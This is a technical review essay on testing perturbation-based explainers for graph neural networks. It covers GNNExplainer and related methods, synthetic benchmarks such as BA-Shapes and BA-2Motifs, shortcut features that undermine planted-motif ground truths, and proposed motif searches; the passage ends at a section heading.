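# Evaluating perturbation-based explainers for graph neural networks: pitfalls in synthetic data, metrics and the final subgraph

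## How perturbation-based explainers work and how they are usually tested

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds in a molecule or people joined by friendships in a social network. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Like other deep networks, it outputs a prediction without a reason. Explainers are methods that try to supply the reason afterwards by marking the part of the input graph that the trained GNN's prediction depended on. Perturbation-based explainers mask parts of the graph, record how the prediction changes, and return a small subgraph as the reason.

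It is hard to check whether that subgraph is the reason for the prediction, because nobody has an independent record of what the network relied on. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by using artificial graphs. They plant a known shape in the graph, such as a house, train a GNN to recognise it, and measure how much of the shape the explainer recovers.

### What a graph neural network computes

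A GNN keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for every node, and recomputes these representations in rounds called layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper behind the best-known explainer, split each layer into three operations. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes, aggregates the messages arriving at each node (by summing or averaging them, for example), and updates the node's representation from the aggregate and its own previous value:

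$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the representation of node $i$ after layer $l$, and $r_{ij}$ is the type of relation between nodes $i$ and $j$, if the graph's relations have types.

A simplified example shows how a GNN turns a graph's shape into numbers. Every node starts with the number 1, and each round replaces a node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The five-node house used throughout this literature is a square plus a top node joined to the square's two upper corners, the "shoulders". After one round, each node's number is its count of neighbours, which is 3 for a shoulder and 2 for both the top and bottom nodes. After a second round, the top has 3 + 3 = 6, a bottom node 3 + 2 = 5 and a shoulder 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, so the three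 roles now have different numbers (ignoring any edges that tie the house to the rest of the graph). A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers, and applies learned weights and a non-linear function in every round.

In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and common variant, the three operations collapse into one matrix formula, which Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, write as

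$$X' = \sigma(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,X\,W)$$

$X$ holds the node representations and $W$ the learned weights. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge) with each node also joined to itself, $\tilde{D}$ holds the resulting neighbour counts, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The two $\tilde{D}$ terms scale down messages between well-connected nodes. If someone deletes an edge to see what happens and the neighbour counts are recomputed, the deletion removes that connection and also gives more weight to the remaining messages at both its ends.

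In node classification, the network maps each node's representation after the last layer to a class. In graph classification, it first pools these representations into one vector, by sum, mean or maximum, and then assigns a class to the whole graph.

Since each layer moves information along one edge, a node's prediction in an $L$-layer network can depend only on nodes within $L$ steps of it. This region is the node's receptive field, or computation graph, and it is where an explainer for node classification has to search. Its size varies enormously. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, reported averages for three synthetic datasets: about 19 nodes and 19 edges in Tree-Cycles, 31 nodes and 34 edges in Tree-Grid, and 304 nodes and 1,106 edges in BA-Shapes. A house has six edges. On BA-Shapes, then, the explainer has to pick out six edges from around 1,100. (Ying and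 colleagues had described the local graphs on which their method trains as having fewer than 100 nodes, which is a good deal smaller.)

### Masks, soft and hard

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods for explaining single predictions into four families. Some estimate importance from gradients or hidden features, some decompose the output score backwards through the layers, some fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour near one input, and some perturb the input. A perturbation-based explainer proposes a mask over edges, nodes or node features, applies it to the input graph, runs the trained GNN on the result, and uses the comparison with the original prediction to improve the mask. It repeats these steps while keeping the GNN's weights fixed.

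A soft mask gives each element a score between 0 and 1, whereas a hard mask either keeps or drops each one. Dropping every element that scores below a chosen threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one. Soft masks are popular because gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. Their drawback is that they can give an edge a weight of 0.5, when the original graph either had that edge or didn't. The survey calls this the "introduced evidence" problem, because fractional values can add new information or noise to the input and so affect the explanation. Some methods compromise with approximately discrete masks, whose values are close to 0 or 1 but still smooth enough for gradient descent.

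### GNNExplainer, step by step

GNNExplainer starts from a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and seeks a small subgraph $G_S$ of the receptive field, with associated node features $X_S$, that carries as much information as possible about the prediction $Y$. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

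$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If a GNN spreads its probability evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits; if it puts 97% on one class and 1% on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The first term, $H(Y)$, doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph, because the trained network is fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, so the explainer searches for a subgraph on which the GNN is as certain as possible.

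Low entropy usually means a high probability for the original class, and Ying and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. But a subgraph that makes the GNN 97% sure of some other class has the same low entropy as one that makes it 97% sure of the original class. For users who want to know why the model predicted a certain class, they recommend a version of the objective that avoids this problem. It replaces the entropy with the negative logarithm of the probability of that class, which is about 0.03 when the probability is 97% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

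The next obstacle is that a receptive field with $M$ edges has $2^M$ possible edge subsets. With 19 edges that is about half a million, which a computer could try one by one, but with 1,106 edges the number has 333 digits. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a fractional weight instead of choosing whole edges. In the derivation, Ying and colleagues include each edge independently with its own probability, then replace the average prediction over many random subgraphs with the prediction on one averaged graph. This replacement gives a valid upper bound only if the objective is convex. They acknowledge that it isn't for neural networks, and justify the step by the quality of the resulting explanations.

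In practice the method learns a matrix $M$ of real numbers (a different $M$ from the edge count above), one entry for each possible edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, so that an entry of 3 becomes 0.95 and an entry of −3 becomes 0.05. Multiplying the result element by element with the adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the receptive field gives the soft-masked graph $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$, and gradient descent adjusts $M$ to minimise

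$$-\log P_\Phi(Y=y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X=X_c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained GNN, $y$ the class to explain and $X_c$ the node features of the receptive field.

On its own, this objective gives no reason to drop a harmless edge, since keeping the entire receptive field would reproduce the original prediction perfectly. Two penalties discourage this. The size penalty is the sum of the mask's elements, multiplied by 0.005 in the original experiments, so any extra edge weight has to improve the prediction enough to offset it. The discreteness penalty adds each element's entropy, which is highest at 0.5 (about 0.69 in natural units) and falls to about 0.20 at 0.95. This tends to move elements towards 0 or 1, but according to the survey, the optimised masks are still soft.

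GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It fills masked features with values sampled from the data, because setting them to zero would miss important features whose values are already near zero.

The last step turns the edge weights into the final subgraph, which a person can inspect. The procedure removes low-weight edges and, for node classification, keeps the connected component that contains the explained node. It uses the highest threshold that leaves at least $K$ edges, where the experimenter sets $K$ (on synthetic data, to the size of the planted motif). The optimisation evaluated the GNN on the softly weighted graph, and the published procedure does not run the GNN again on the final subgraph to check whether the prediction stays the same.

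### Four other explainers

GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for every prediction. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) instead trained one small neural network, PGExplainer, to score edges for all predictions. For each edge, it takes the GNN's representations of the two end nodes (and of the explained node, in node classification) and outputs a probability of keeping the edge. Like GNNExplainer, it is trained to keep edges that preserve the prediction, using approximately discrete masks sampled with those probabilities. Once trained, it ran up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

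ZORRO (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) uses hard masks over nodes and features. It greedily adds one node or feature at a time. After each addition, it fills everything unselected with random values from the dataset and measures how often the GNN still predicts the original class. It stops once that share passes a chosen level, 85% or 98% in the experiments. The aim is to find inputs that preserve the prediction whatever values the rest of the input takes. Funke and colleagues had good reason to use random values, because when they filled with zeros, an empty explanation kept the original prediction in up to half of the cases on one citation dataset.

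CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues, looks for the fewest edge deletions that change the GNN's prediction. Its output is a counterfactual explanation, meaning that the GNN would have predicted another class if these edges had been missing. The method learns real-valued scores but thresholds them at 0.5 in every round before running the GNN, so it tests a hard mask. On BA-Shapes it deleted 2.4 edges on average, and for 39% of nodes it found no deletion that changed the prediction.

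SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), searches over connected subgraphs instead of scoring edges. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to prune nodes step by step, and ranks each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures the average change in the GNN's output when the candidate joins various selections of the surrounding nodes. The selection is hard, meaning each node is either included or excluded, and it favours subgraphs whose presence raises the predicted score over those that are only sufficient on their own. It is slow, taking 21 to 52 seconds per explanation in the experiments of *TopoSHAP* (2026).

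The edges that preserve a prediction may not be the ones whose deletion changes it. Lucic and colleagues deleted GNNExplainer's top edges on BA-Shapes, taking as many as the house motif has, and the GNN's prediction stayed the same for 82% of nodes. They note that GNNExplainer was not designed for this task, and the result doesn't prove its explanations wrong, because edges can be enough for a prediction without being necessary if the rest of the graph also supports the same class. Two explainers can therefore both work as intended and return quite different edges for the same node.

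### The standard test

For real data there is rarely an answer key. Lucic and colleagues knew of no real node-classification dataset with known explanations, and Funke and colleagues liken collecting one to asking the trained model what it was thinking. Hence the synthetic test, which Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, set out in four steps:

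1. Generate a base graph, attach copies of a motif at random places, and add some random edges as noise.
2. Train a GNN to predict labels that depend on the motif.
3. Run the explainer on the trained GNN's predictions, which yields a mask over each receptive field.
4. If the mask is soft, cut away the low-scoring edges to get the final subgraph, and score the explanation against the motif.

The motif serves as the reference explanation, usually called the ground truth. Many papers score the edge ranking from step 3 directly, usually with ROC AUC, and use the final subgraph for pictures.

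Ying and colleagues introduced most of the test graphs. To build BA-Shapes, they start with a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. They attach 80 five-node houses to randomly selected nodes and then add $0.1N$ random edges, where $N$ is the number of nodes. The resulting graph has 700 nodes in four classes: 80 tops, 160 shoulders, 160 bottom nodes and the 300 nodes outside any house. The nodes have no features, so the GNN must rely on the graph's structure alone. Published tables list about 4,100 edges because they count each edge in both directions; the average of 5.87 neighbours per node gives roughly 2,055 distinct edges.

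Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles, the motifs, to a balanced binary tree of eight levels, and labels each node by whether it is in a cycle. Tree-Grid is the same but uses 3-by-3 grids instead of cycles. The papers give 80 motifs for each dataset, but for Tree-Cycles that number doesn't match the listed node count. A binary tree with eight levels below the root has 511 nodes, so 80 cycles would bring the total to 991. Luo and Lucic and their colleagues both list 871, the total for 60 cycles. (For Tree-Grid, 511 + 80 × 9 gives the listed 1,231.) Anyone rebuilding Tree-Cycles from the description alone would get a different graph from the one in the tables.

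Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs for graph classification. Each graph has 25 nodes and consists of a Barabási–Albert base with one of two motifs attached, a house or a five-node cycle. The motif determines the class. They report 800 graphs in the text but 1,000 in a table. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses 1,000 graphs. A three-layer GNN trained on 800 of them classified all of the other 200 correctly.

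The test relies on this high accuracy. The label depends on the motif by construction and the GNN predicts the label almost perfectly, so the GNN must be using the motif, and a good explainer should return it. But the GNN's use of the motif is inferred from these two facts, and the reference explanation is only as good as that inference. The GNN might need only part of the motif to predict the label, such as half of the house.

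GNNExplainer did well on this test when it appeared. Ying and colleagues compared it with a gradient method and with the attention weights of a graph attention network, and reported that it beat them by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest of their datasets. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported gains for PGExplainer of up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification, again using motif edges as the ground truth.

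The approach is still in use. *TopoSHAP*, from November 2026, scores explainers by their overlap with annotated motifs in molecules. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) first tested GNNExplainer and three other methods on planted signals, then applied them to a GNN trained on breast cancer gene data to see whether the explanations concentrated around known cancer genes. The GNNs trained on the synthetic data had perfect test accuracy, so the paper attributed any differences in the explainers' scores to the explainers rather than to a failure of prediction. Perfect accuracy shows that a model can do the task but leaves open whether it uses the planted signal, which matters to a biologist who wants to read gene names off an explanation.

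### The 2021 critique

Himmelhuber and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, put this kind of evaluation itself to the test. Their study is short. They trained a plain three-layer GCN, worked with BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and concentrated on GNNExplainer, with a few figures for PGExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer. (They class the latter as a soft-mask method, despite its thresholding.) One architecture and two artificial graphs can show that a fault exists, though hardly how common it is across the field. They name three pitfalls, and propose a remedy for each:

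- **Data.** The planted motif makes sense to people, but the trained GNN may base its prediction on something else, often something smaller, and then the motif is the wrong answer key.
- **Metrics.** Papers use the word "accuracy" for quite different quantities, and the usual ranking score flatters an explainer when almost all edges lie outside the motif.
- **Final subgraph.** Cutting the scores down to a few edges can make the GNN predict a different class from the one the subgraph is supposed to explain, and experimenters often set the size of the cut with the answer already in hand.

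## Checking whether the model really uses the planted motif

The first of the three pitfalls is that the GNN may not use the planted motif, which serves as the ground-truth explanation. The dataset's creator assigns labels according to the motif, but training only rewards the GNN for predicting those labels correctly. The GNN may therefore learn to use another graph property that correlates with the label if that property is easier to compute.

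Tree-Cycles has a property like this. In a balanced binary tree, inner nodes have three neighbours and leaves have one. In each attached six-node cycle, five nodes have exactly two neighbours, and the sixth has a third because of its link to the tree. In the 871-node version with 60 cycles, leaving out any noise edges, a rule that labels a node as a cycle node if it has exactly two neighbours is about 90% accurate. It correctly labels 300 of the 360 cycle nodes and all the tree nodes except the root and the 30 or so leaves from which a cycle hangs. Yet the rule looks only at a node's own edges and couldn't tell a cycle from a long path.

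Suppose a trained GNN worked this way. A correct explainer would rank the node's own two edges first and the rest in arbitrary order. In a receptive field of 19 edges, its top six would contain about three of the six cycle edges on average, or half the motif. An explainer that marked the nearest ring without using the network would recover all of it. A GNN with near-perfect accuracy must use more than this rule, but not necessarily the whole cycle. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether the model used the ground truth at all.

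### What the network predicts from the motif alone

Himmelhuber and colleagues checked this for BA-Shapes by feeding their GCN only part of the graph around a house node and recording the entropy of its output. GNNExplainer searches for subgraphs that give low entropy, so if the house is the best explanation, it should give lower entropy than cruder alternatives. They compared the house with the entire receptive field and with the target node alone.

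| Input to the GNN | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House motif | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Entire receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

They conclude that the motif does not have consistently lower entropy than the trivial baselines. This is true only because of shoulder nodes, where the motif's entropy is 0.03 higher than the receptive field's. For top and bottom nodes, the motif has the lowest entropy. They report no spread for these averages, and the last row suggests that the second decimal may be unreliable. Nodes in BA-Shapes have no features, so the network receives the same input for an isolated node whichever role it had in the house. All three entries in that row should therefore be identical, but they differ by 0.01.

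It's also odd to count it against the motif when the receptive field gives only slightly higher confidence. The receptive field is the network's normal input, and on BA-Shapes it averages about 1,100 edges. If the network is almost as confident with only the motif's six edges, that is fairly good evidence in the motif's favor.

A bigger problem, which GNNExplainer's entropy objective shares, is that a wrong prediction can have low entropy. The isolated node shows how little entropy has to do with being right. The network has to give it the same prediction every time, and that prediction can be correct for at most one of the three roles, yet the entropy is practically the same for all three. The values are also surprisingly high. The maximum for four classes is 1.39 nats or 2 bits, and the table doesn't list the unit. If the other three classes are equally likely, an entropy of 1.31 corresponds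 to a probability of roughly 43% for the favoured class in nats, or 72% in bits. Either way, this GCN was quite unsure about top nodes even with its full input, and Himmelhuber and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

Their other experiment is more convincing because it also records whether the prediction was correct. For left shoulder nodes, they fed the network several candidate explanations, including the house, the triangle at its top, the square at its bottom, and single nodes. The network predicted the correct class in nearly all cases when given the house, but it did the same with the triangle or the square, and with similarly low entropy. They argue that, by Occam's razor, the smaller shapes are the better explanations.

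The triangle has three edges and the square four, and they share only the edge between the two shoulders. An explainer that returned just the triangle would recover 50% of the house, and one that returned just the square 67%, although either shape is enough for the prediction. So the house is too large as a reference explanation, at least for these nodes. But the experiment doesn't single out a replacement. When the network sees the complete house it could be using the triangle, the square or some of both, and a bare triangle is in any case an unusual input for a network trained on one 700-node graph. (Himmelhuber and colleagues would search over such candidates and make the best one the new reference.)

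### Five ways a reference explanation can fail

Also in 2021, Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer published a more systematic account of the problem, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They criticise the existing synthetic datasets but, despite the title, recommend synthetic data with known explanations, and they built three such datasets themselves. Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises the failure cases they identified in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. The small examples below are mostly simplified illustrations.

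A network may assign graphs to one class only because they lack the other class's motif. Suppose graphs of class A contain motif A, graphs of class B contain motif B, and the network scores each graph by adding 10 for every motif B and subtracting a constant bias of 5. It predicts B if the score is positive and A otherwise. A graph of class A scores −5, and its score stays the same if motif A is deleted. The network does not use motif A, so an explainer that fails to find it is correct.

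Something like this seems to happen on real data. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) generates graphs that a GNN assigns to a given class as confidently as possible, rather than explaining single predictions. Wang and Shen applied it to a GNN trained on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled as mutagenic or not. The graph generated for the non-mutagenic class had no distinctive pattern, yet the network gave that class a probability of 1. Over 1,000 random graphs, it gave the non-mutagenic class an average probability of 0.93. There may be no group of atoms that explains why this network called a molecule non-mutagenic, but a perturbation-based explainer will return some anyway.

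In the case of the triangle and the square, the evidence is redundant. Part of the motif is enough for the prediction, so nobody should expect an explainer to return all of it. Redundancy also undermines tests that delete the explanation and check whether the prediction changes. If a class means "contains motif A or motif B" and a graph contains both, deleting either one doesn't change the prediction, so each looks unimportant. This is part of why Faber and colleagues object to such tests on real-world graphs.

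Sometimes the reference is correct but too easy to find. All five nodes of a house lie within two steps of each other, and apart from noise edges only one edge leads out of it. A method that marks whatever is close to the explained node will therefore find much of the house without using the model. Personalised PageRank does roughly this. It scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if the walk keeps restarting at the explained node, and its scores would be the same for an untrained model. *GraphFramEx* (Amara et al., 2022) compared methods for node classification and found that personalised PageRank performed best on the synthetic benchmarks, so a high score on them doesn't even show that a method used the model.

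The GNN may also be bad at the task. If it classifies 70% of house nodes correctly, the intact house is a doubtful reference for the other 30%, where something led to a wrong class. An explainer that correctly identifies what caused those errors gets a lower score.

In the last case, the architecture has to process parts of the graph outside the reference. For example, a node's label might depend only on its own colour, while the network is a plain GCN, which mixes each node's colour with those of its neighbours in every layer. The neighbours' colours then affect the output even though the label doesn't depend on them. A faithful explainer has to mark them, but they count as errors when compared with the reference.

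Only one of the five problems, a weak network, reliably shows up as low test accuracy. The usual precaution of training the GNN to almost perfect accuracy therefore does little against the other four.

### Counting edges in BA-2Motifs

In BA-2Motifs, the GNN has to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a five-node cycle, but it can classify the whole dataset perfectly just by counting edges. Each graph has 25 nodes, 20 of which form the Barabási–Albert base. The base is a tree, so it has 19 edges. A cycle adds five edges and a house adds six, and one more edge links the motif to the base. A cycle graph therefore has 19 + 5 + 1 = 25 edges, and a house graph has 26. Because every edge has two ends, the average degree (the average number of neighbours per node) is 2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00 for every cycle graph and 2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08 for every house graph.

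A single layer is enough for this. In the simplified GNN that sums neighbours' numbers, each node's number after one round is its degree. These add up to 50 for a cycle graph and 52 for a house graph, so the network needs only a threshold at 51. Deleting any one edge from a house graph lowers the total to 50 and changes the prediction to "cycle", whether the edge was in the house or on the far side of the base. All 26 edges therefore matter equally for this network, so a correct explainer has no basis for ranking the six house edges above the rest and would do no better than chance when scored against the motif.

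Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found this shortcut, looked for networks that use it, and found the same flaw in two related datasets. In BA2grid, one class consists of plain Barabási–Albert graphs, with average degrees from 1.87 to 1.93, and the other has a 3-by-3 grid attached, with average degrees from 2.20 to 2.40. In GridHouse, where one class has both a grid and a house and the other has only one of them, the ranges are closer (2.06 to 2.30 and 2.34 to 2.50) but still don't overlap. A fourth dataset, HouseColors, distinguishes green houses from blue ones. Average degree ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 in both of its classes, so counting edges doesn't help to tell them apart.

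They trained three architectures on each dataset. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) and GraphConv (GC) are convolutional networks, which learn separate weights for each layer. The Graph Echo State Network (GESN) is a recursive network, which applies one layer repeatedly with fixed random weights and trains only the final classifier. The best model of each architecture reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test data of every dataset.

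To see what each network had learned, they ran explainers on it and compared the resulting node scores with two reference explanations, the motif and the set of high-degree nodes. (They describe the latter as nodes with a degree greater than 3, but their follow-up paper has 3 or more, which would include the shoulders of a house.) Their measure of plausibility is the probability that a randomly chosen node from the reference gets a higher score than a randomly chosen node outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the explainers, Integrated Gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input feature on the way from a blank input to the real one. Another, class activation mapping (CAM), splits the network's final score into one contribution per node. The results for BA-2Motifs were:

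| Network | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, high degree | CAM, motif | CAM, high degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Integrated Gradients looks mediocre on the recursive network when scored against the motif, but it is flawless when scored against high-degree nodes. On GIN, it looks flawless against the motif and is worse than guessing against high-degree nodes. The explainer and the graphs are the same in both cases, so the scores change only because the reference does, and the reference that fits the recursive network is different from the one that fits GIN.

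A network that cannot recognise a house or a cycle can still produce a plausibility of almost 0.8 because so many nodes in the base are leaves, so the 0.776 need not indicate partial success. A typical base might have 13 nodes with one neighbour, four with two and three with more than three. The house has three nodes with three neighbours (the two shoulders and, say, the bottom node linked to the base) and two nodes with two. If a network scores nodes purely by their degree, each three-neighbour node in the house outranks 17 of the 20 base nodes, which gives 0.85. Each two-neighbour node outranks 13 and ties with four, which gives 0.75 if a tie counts as half. The average over the house is 0.81, and the same calculation for a cycle gives 0.77.

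This experiment is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues test whether explainers can be trusted by using explainers to find out what the networks do. On GridHouse, their two explainers disagree about GIN: Integrated Gradients fits the high-degree nodes better (1.0 against 0.834), and CAM fits the motif better (0.903 against 0.847). They suspect that Integrated Gradients is biased towards high-degree nodes when the node features are meaningless. HouseColors, which offers no degree shortcut, works as a control. There both explainers agreed with the motif, as they should, at 0.947 or above for all three networks.

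They also ran GNNExplainer, and set it aside as unreliable because its plausibility was mostly close to that of random scores. Measured against the motif on BA-2Motifs, its plausibility was 0.367 for the recursive network, 0.704 for GIN and 0.843 for GC. But the recursive network apparently doesn't use the motif, so the 0.367 isn't evidence against GNNExplainer. They don't report GNNExplainer's plausibility against the high-degree nodes. The result on HouseColors with GIN is better evidence that GNNExplainer is unreliable, because it scored 0.517 there and the other two explainers scored 0.99.

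### The same dataset needs different answer keys

In a follow-up, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, varied the number of layers. They kept every model with an average cross-validation accuracy above 90%, applied CAM, and averaged the plausibility over all models of the same type and depth. These are their results for BA-2Motifs:

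| Layers | GIN, motif | GIN, high degree | GC, motif | GC, high degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The first row partly addresses the worry about circularity. A one-layer network on nodes without features can use only neighbour counts, so we know the right answer in advance, and CAM finds it, with 1.00 for high degree. The 0.78 for the motif is also about what the hand calculation gives for a network that uses only degree.

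Deeper networks shift towards using the motif, GIN from two layers on and GC from three. This may explain an inconsistency in the earlier results. The first paper concluded that convolutional networks prefer the motif, but on BA-2Motifs its GC model fitted the high-degree nodes better under both explainers. That model's CAM scores of 0.843 and 0.965 nearly match the averages for two-layer GC networks in the follow-up, so the selected model may have been shallow.

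Two other architectures, the recursive network and Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), kept using degree throughout. PNA rescales incoming messages by the number of neighbours, so it has direct access to the degree. On BA-2Motifs, PNA's plausibility was between 0.96 and 1.00 for high degree at every depth, and never above 0.78 for the motif. This is a good real example of an architecture leading a network to use something other than the planted reference.

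Even architecture and depth don't always determine whether a model uses the planted motif. Among two-layer GIN models on BA-2Motifs, those with small weights matched the high-degree nodes better, while those with large weights matched the motif better. Two training runs of the same network on the same data can therefore need different reference explanations, so a single reference fixed by the dataset, such as the planted motif, can't be right for both.

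Most comparisons of explainers could not have revealed this. Longa and colleagues point out that several earlier comparisons, including the survey by Yuan and colleagues, tested explainers on only one GNN architecture. If that architecture didn't use the planted motif, every explainer in the comparison was scored against the wrong ground truth.

### Swapping the motif for a look-alike

A more direct way to find out whether a network needs the motif is to replace it with something similar and see if the prediction changes. Wang and Shen did this with a GCN trained on graphs with coloured nodes. There were five classes, one for each of four motifs and one for graphs with none of them. One of the motifs, House-X, is a house with both diagonals of its square drawn in. The network's test accuracy was 99.64%.

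Wang and Shen's method generated a graph for House-X that did not contain a House-X, though the network gave that class a probability of 1. They guessed the network's rule from what this graph and the real motif had in common. Under this rule, nodes of certain colours should have three neighbours, nodes of other colours should have four, and the neighbours should differ in colour. They then drew eight other motifs that satisfy the rule, and attached each of them, and the real House-X, to the same node in each of 5,000 base graphs.

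The network recognised the real House-X in 4,990 of the 5,000 graphs. It also reported a House-X in 55% to 88% of the graphs with each look-alike (2,749 to 4,403 graphs), although the correct label for all of these was "no motif". This failure did not show up in the test error, which was below 0.4%, because the test set did not require the network to distinguish the House-X from its look-alikes.

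This is better evidence than the entropy table or the plausibility scores. The inputs are whole graphs, with a motif attached to a base as in training, and once the look-alikes exist, the result depends only on the network's predictions, not on an explainer. But the test covers only one network on one dataset, though the paper reports a similar result for another of the dataset's motifs, a complete graph of four nodes. It also shows which shapes the network accepts, which isn't quite the same as showing which edges it relied on in a particular graph.

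Some of this blindness is unavoidable. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), which builds replacement datasets with this limit in mind, explains that an ordinary message-passing GNN can only base its decisions on information that reaches each node from its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. For example, in a six-node cycle and in two separate triangles, all without node features, every node has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours. With the summing rule, every node in either graph has the value 2 after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three, and no number of rounds will separate the two graphs. The network can't check that a ring closes after six steps. So on Tree-Cycles, an ordinary GNN can't detect the cycle itself, only patterns of neighbour counts that cycles happen to produce.

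On the oldest datasets, these problems may distort the published rankings of explainers less than one would fear. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explainers in two ways on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. One way scored them against the reference explanation. The other used no reference and measured whether the network's prediction changes when the explanation is removed and stays the same when only the explanation is kept. The two rankings were strongly correlated on all three datasets, which would be hard to explain if the networks didn't use the motifs at all. But a network that uses only the triangle would produce much the same correlation, because an explainer that finds more of the house will usually find more of the triangle too. The planted motif may therefore be good enough to rank explainers on these datasets and still be the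 wrong answer for an individual prediction.

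## Building test graphs with a dependable reference explanation

A researcher can get a better reference explanation than the planted motif either by training the GNN first and then finding out which part of the graph it uses, or by designing the data so that an accurate GNN has only one part it can use. Himmelhuber and colleagues proposed the first approach. Most later benchmarks use the second, with mixed success.

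### Searching for the reference after training

The remedy that Himmelhuber and colleagues propose is a motif search:

1. Train the GNN on the synthetic graph as usual.
2. List candidate motifs around the target node, such as the house, its triangle, its square and single nodes.
3. Feed each candidate to the GNN on its own, and record the entropy of the output and whether the predicted class is correct.
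4. Make the best candidate the reference explanation for that class and that GNN.

The main advantage is that the reference is specific to each trained network, so a GNN that needs the whole house gets a different reference from one that needs only the triangle. The search also takes little compute as long as the candidates are parts of the motif. A house has six edges and therefore only 63 non-empty edge subsets, so a computer can try them all.

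But it isn't clear what "best" means in step 4. Himmelhuber and colleagues expect the search to give the most compact explanation, yet low entropy doesn't favour small candidates. In their measurements for shoulder nodes, the entire receptive field had lower entropy than the house (0.93 against 0.96), so a search for the lowest value would choose the receptive field, with about 1,100 edges, over the house, with six. A more workable rule would be to take the smallest candidate that gives the correct class with an entropy within, say, 0.05 of the lowest. That tolerance partly determines the reference explanation, so it should be fixed before anyone runs an explainer.

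The search can also find only what is on the list. For example, if a GNN classifies BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges, all 26 edges of a house graph matter equally, so no part of the house is the right reference.

A further problem, which Himmelhuber and colleagues don't discuss, is that the motif search selects by almost the same quantity that GNNExplainer optimises. Apart from its penalties on the mask, GNNExplainer maximises the probability $p$ of the predicted class. The motif search looks for low entropy among candidates that give the correct class. On a dataset with two classes, such as Tree-Cycles, a correct prediction has $p > 0.5$, where entropy always falls as $p$ rises. If the original prediction was correct, the two criteria therefore rank the candidates identically. The reference is then the candidate on a short list that scores best on GNNExplainer's own objective, leaving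 aside the mask penalties, and the test mostly measures how well gradient descent finds it.

Motif search could underrate explainers that define an explanation differently. Suppose a GNN recognises a shoulder node when either the triangle or the square is present. CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edge deletions that change the prediction, and here one is enough, because the edge between the two shoulders belongs to both shapes. That explanation is correct, but it recovers only one of three edges if the search has chosen the triangle as the reference. This argument rests on the definitions, and Himmelhuber and colleagues did not rescore any explainers against searched references, so the size of the bias is unknown. Still, motif search seems better suited to checking whether a planted motif is too large than to ranking different kinds of explainer.

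### Tasks meant to have only one explanation

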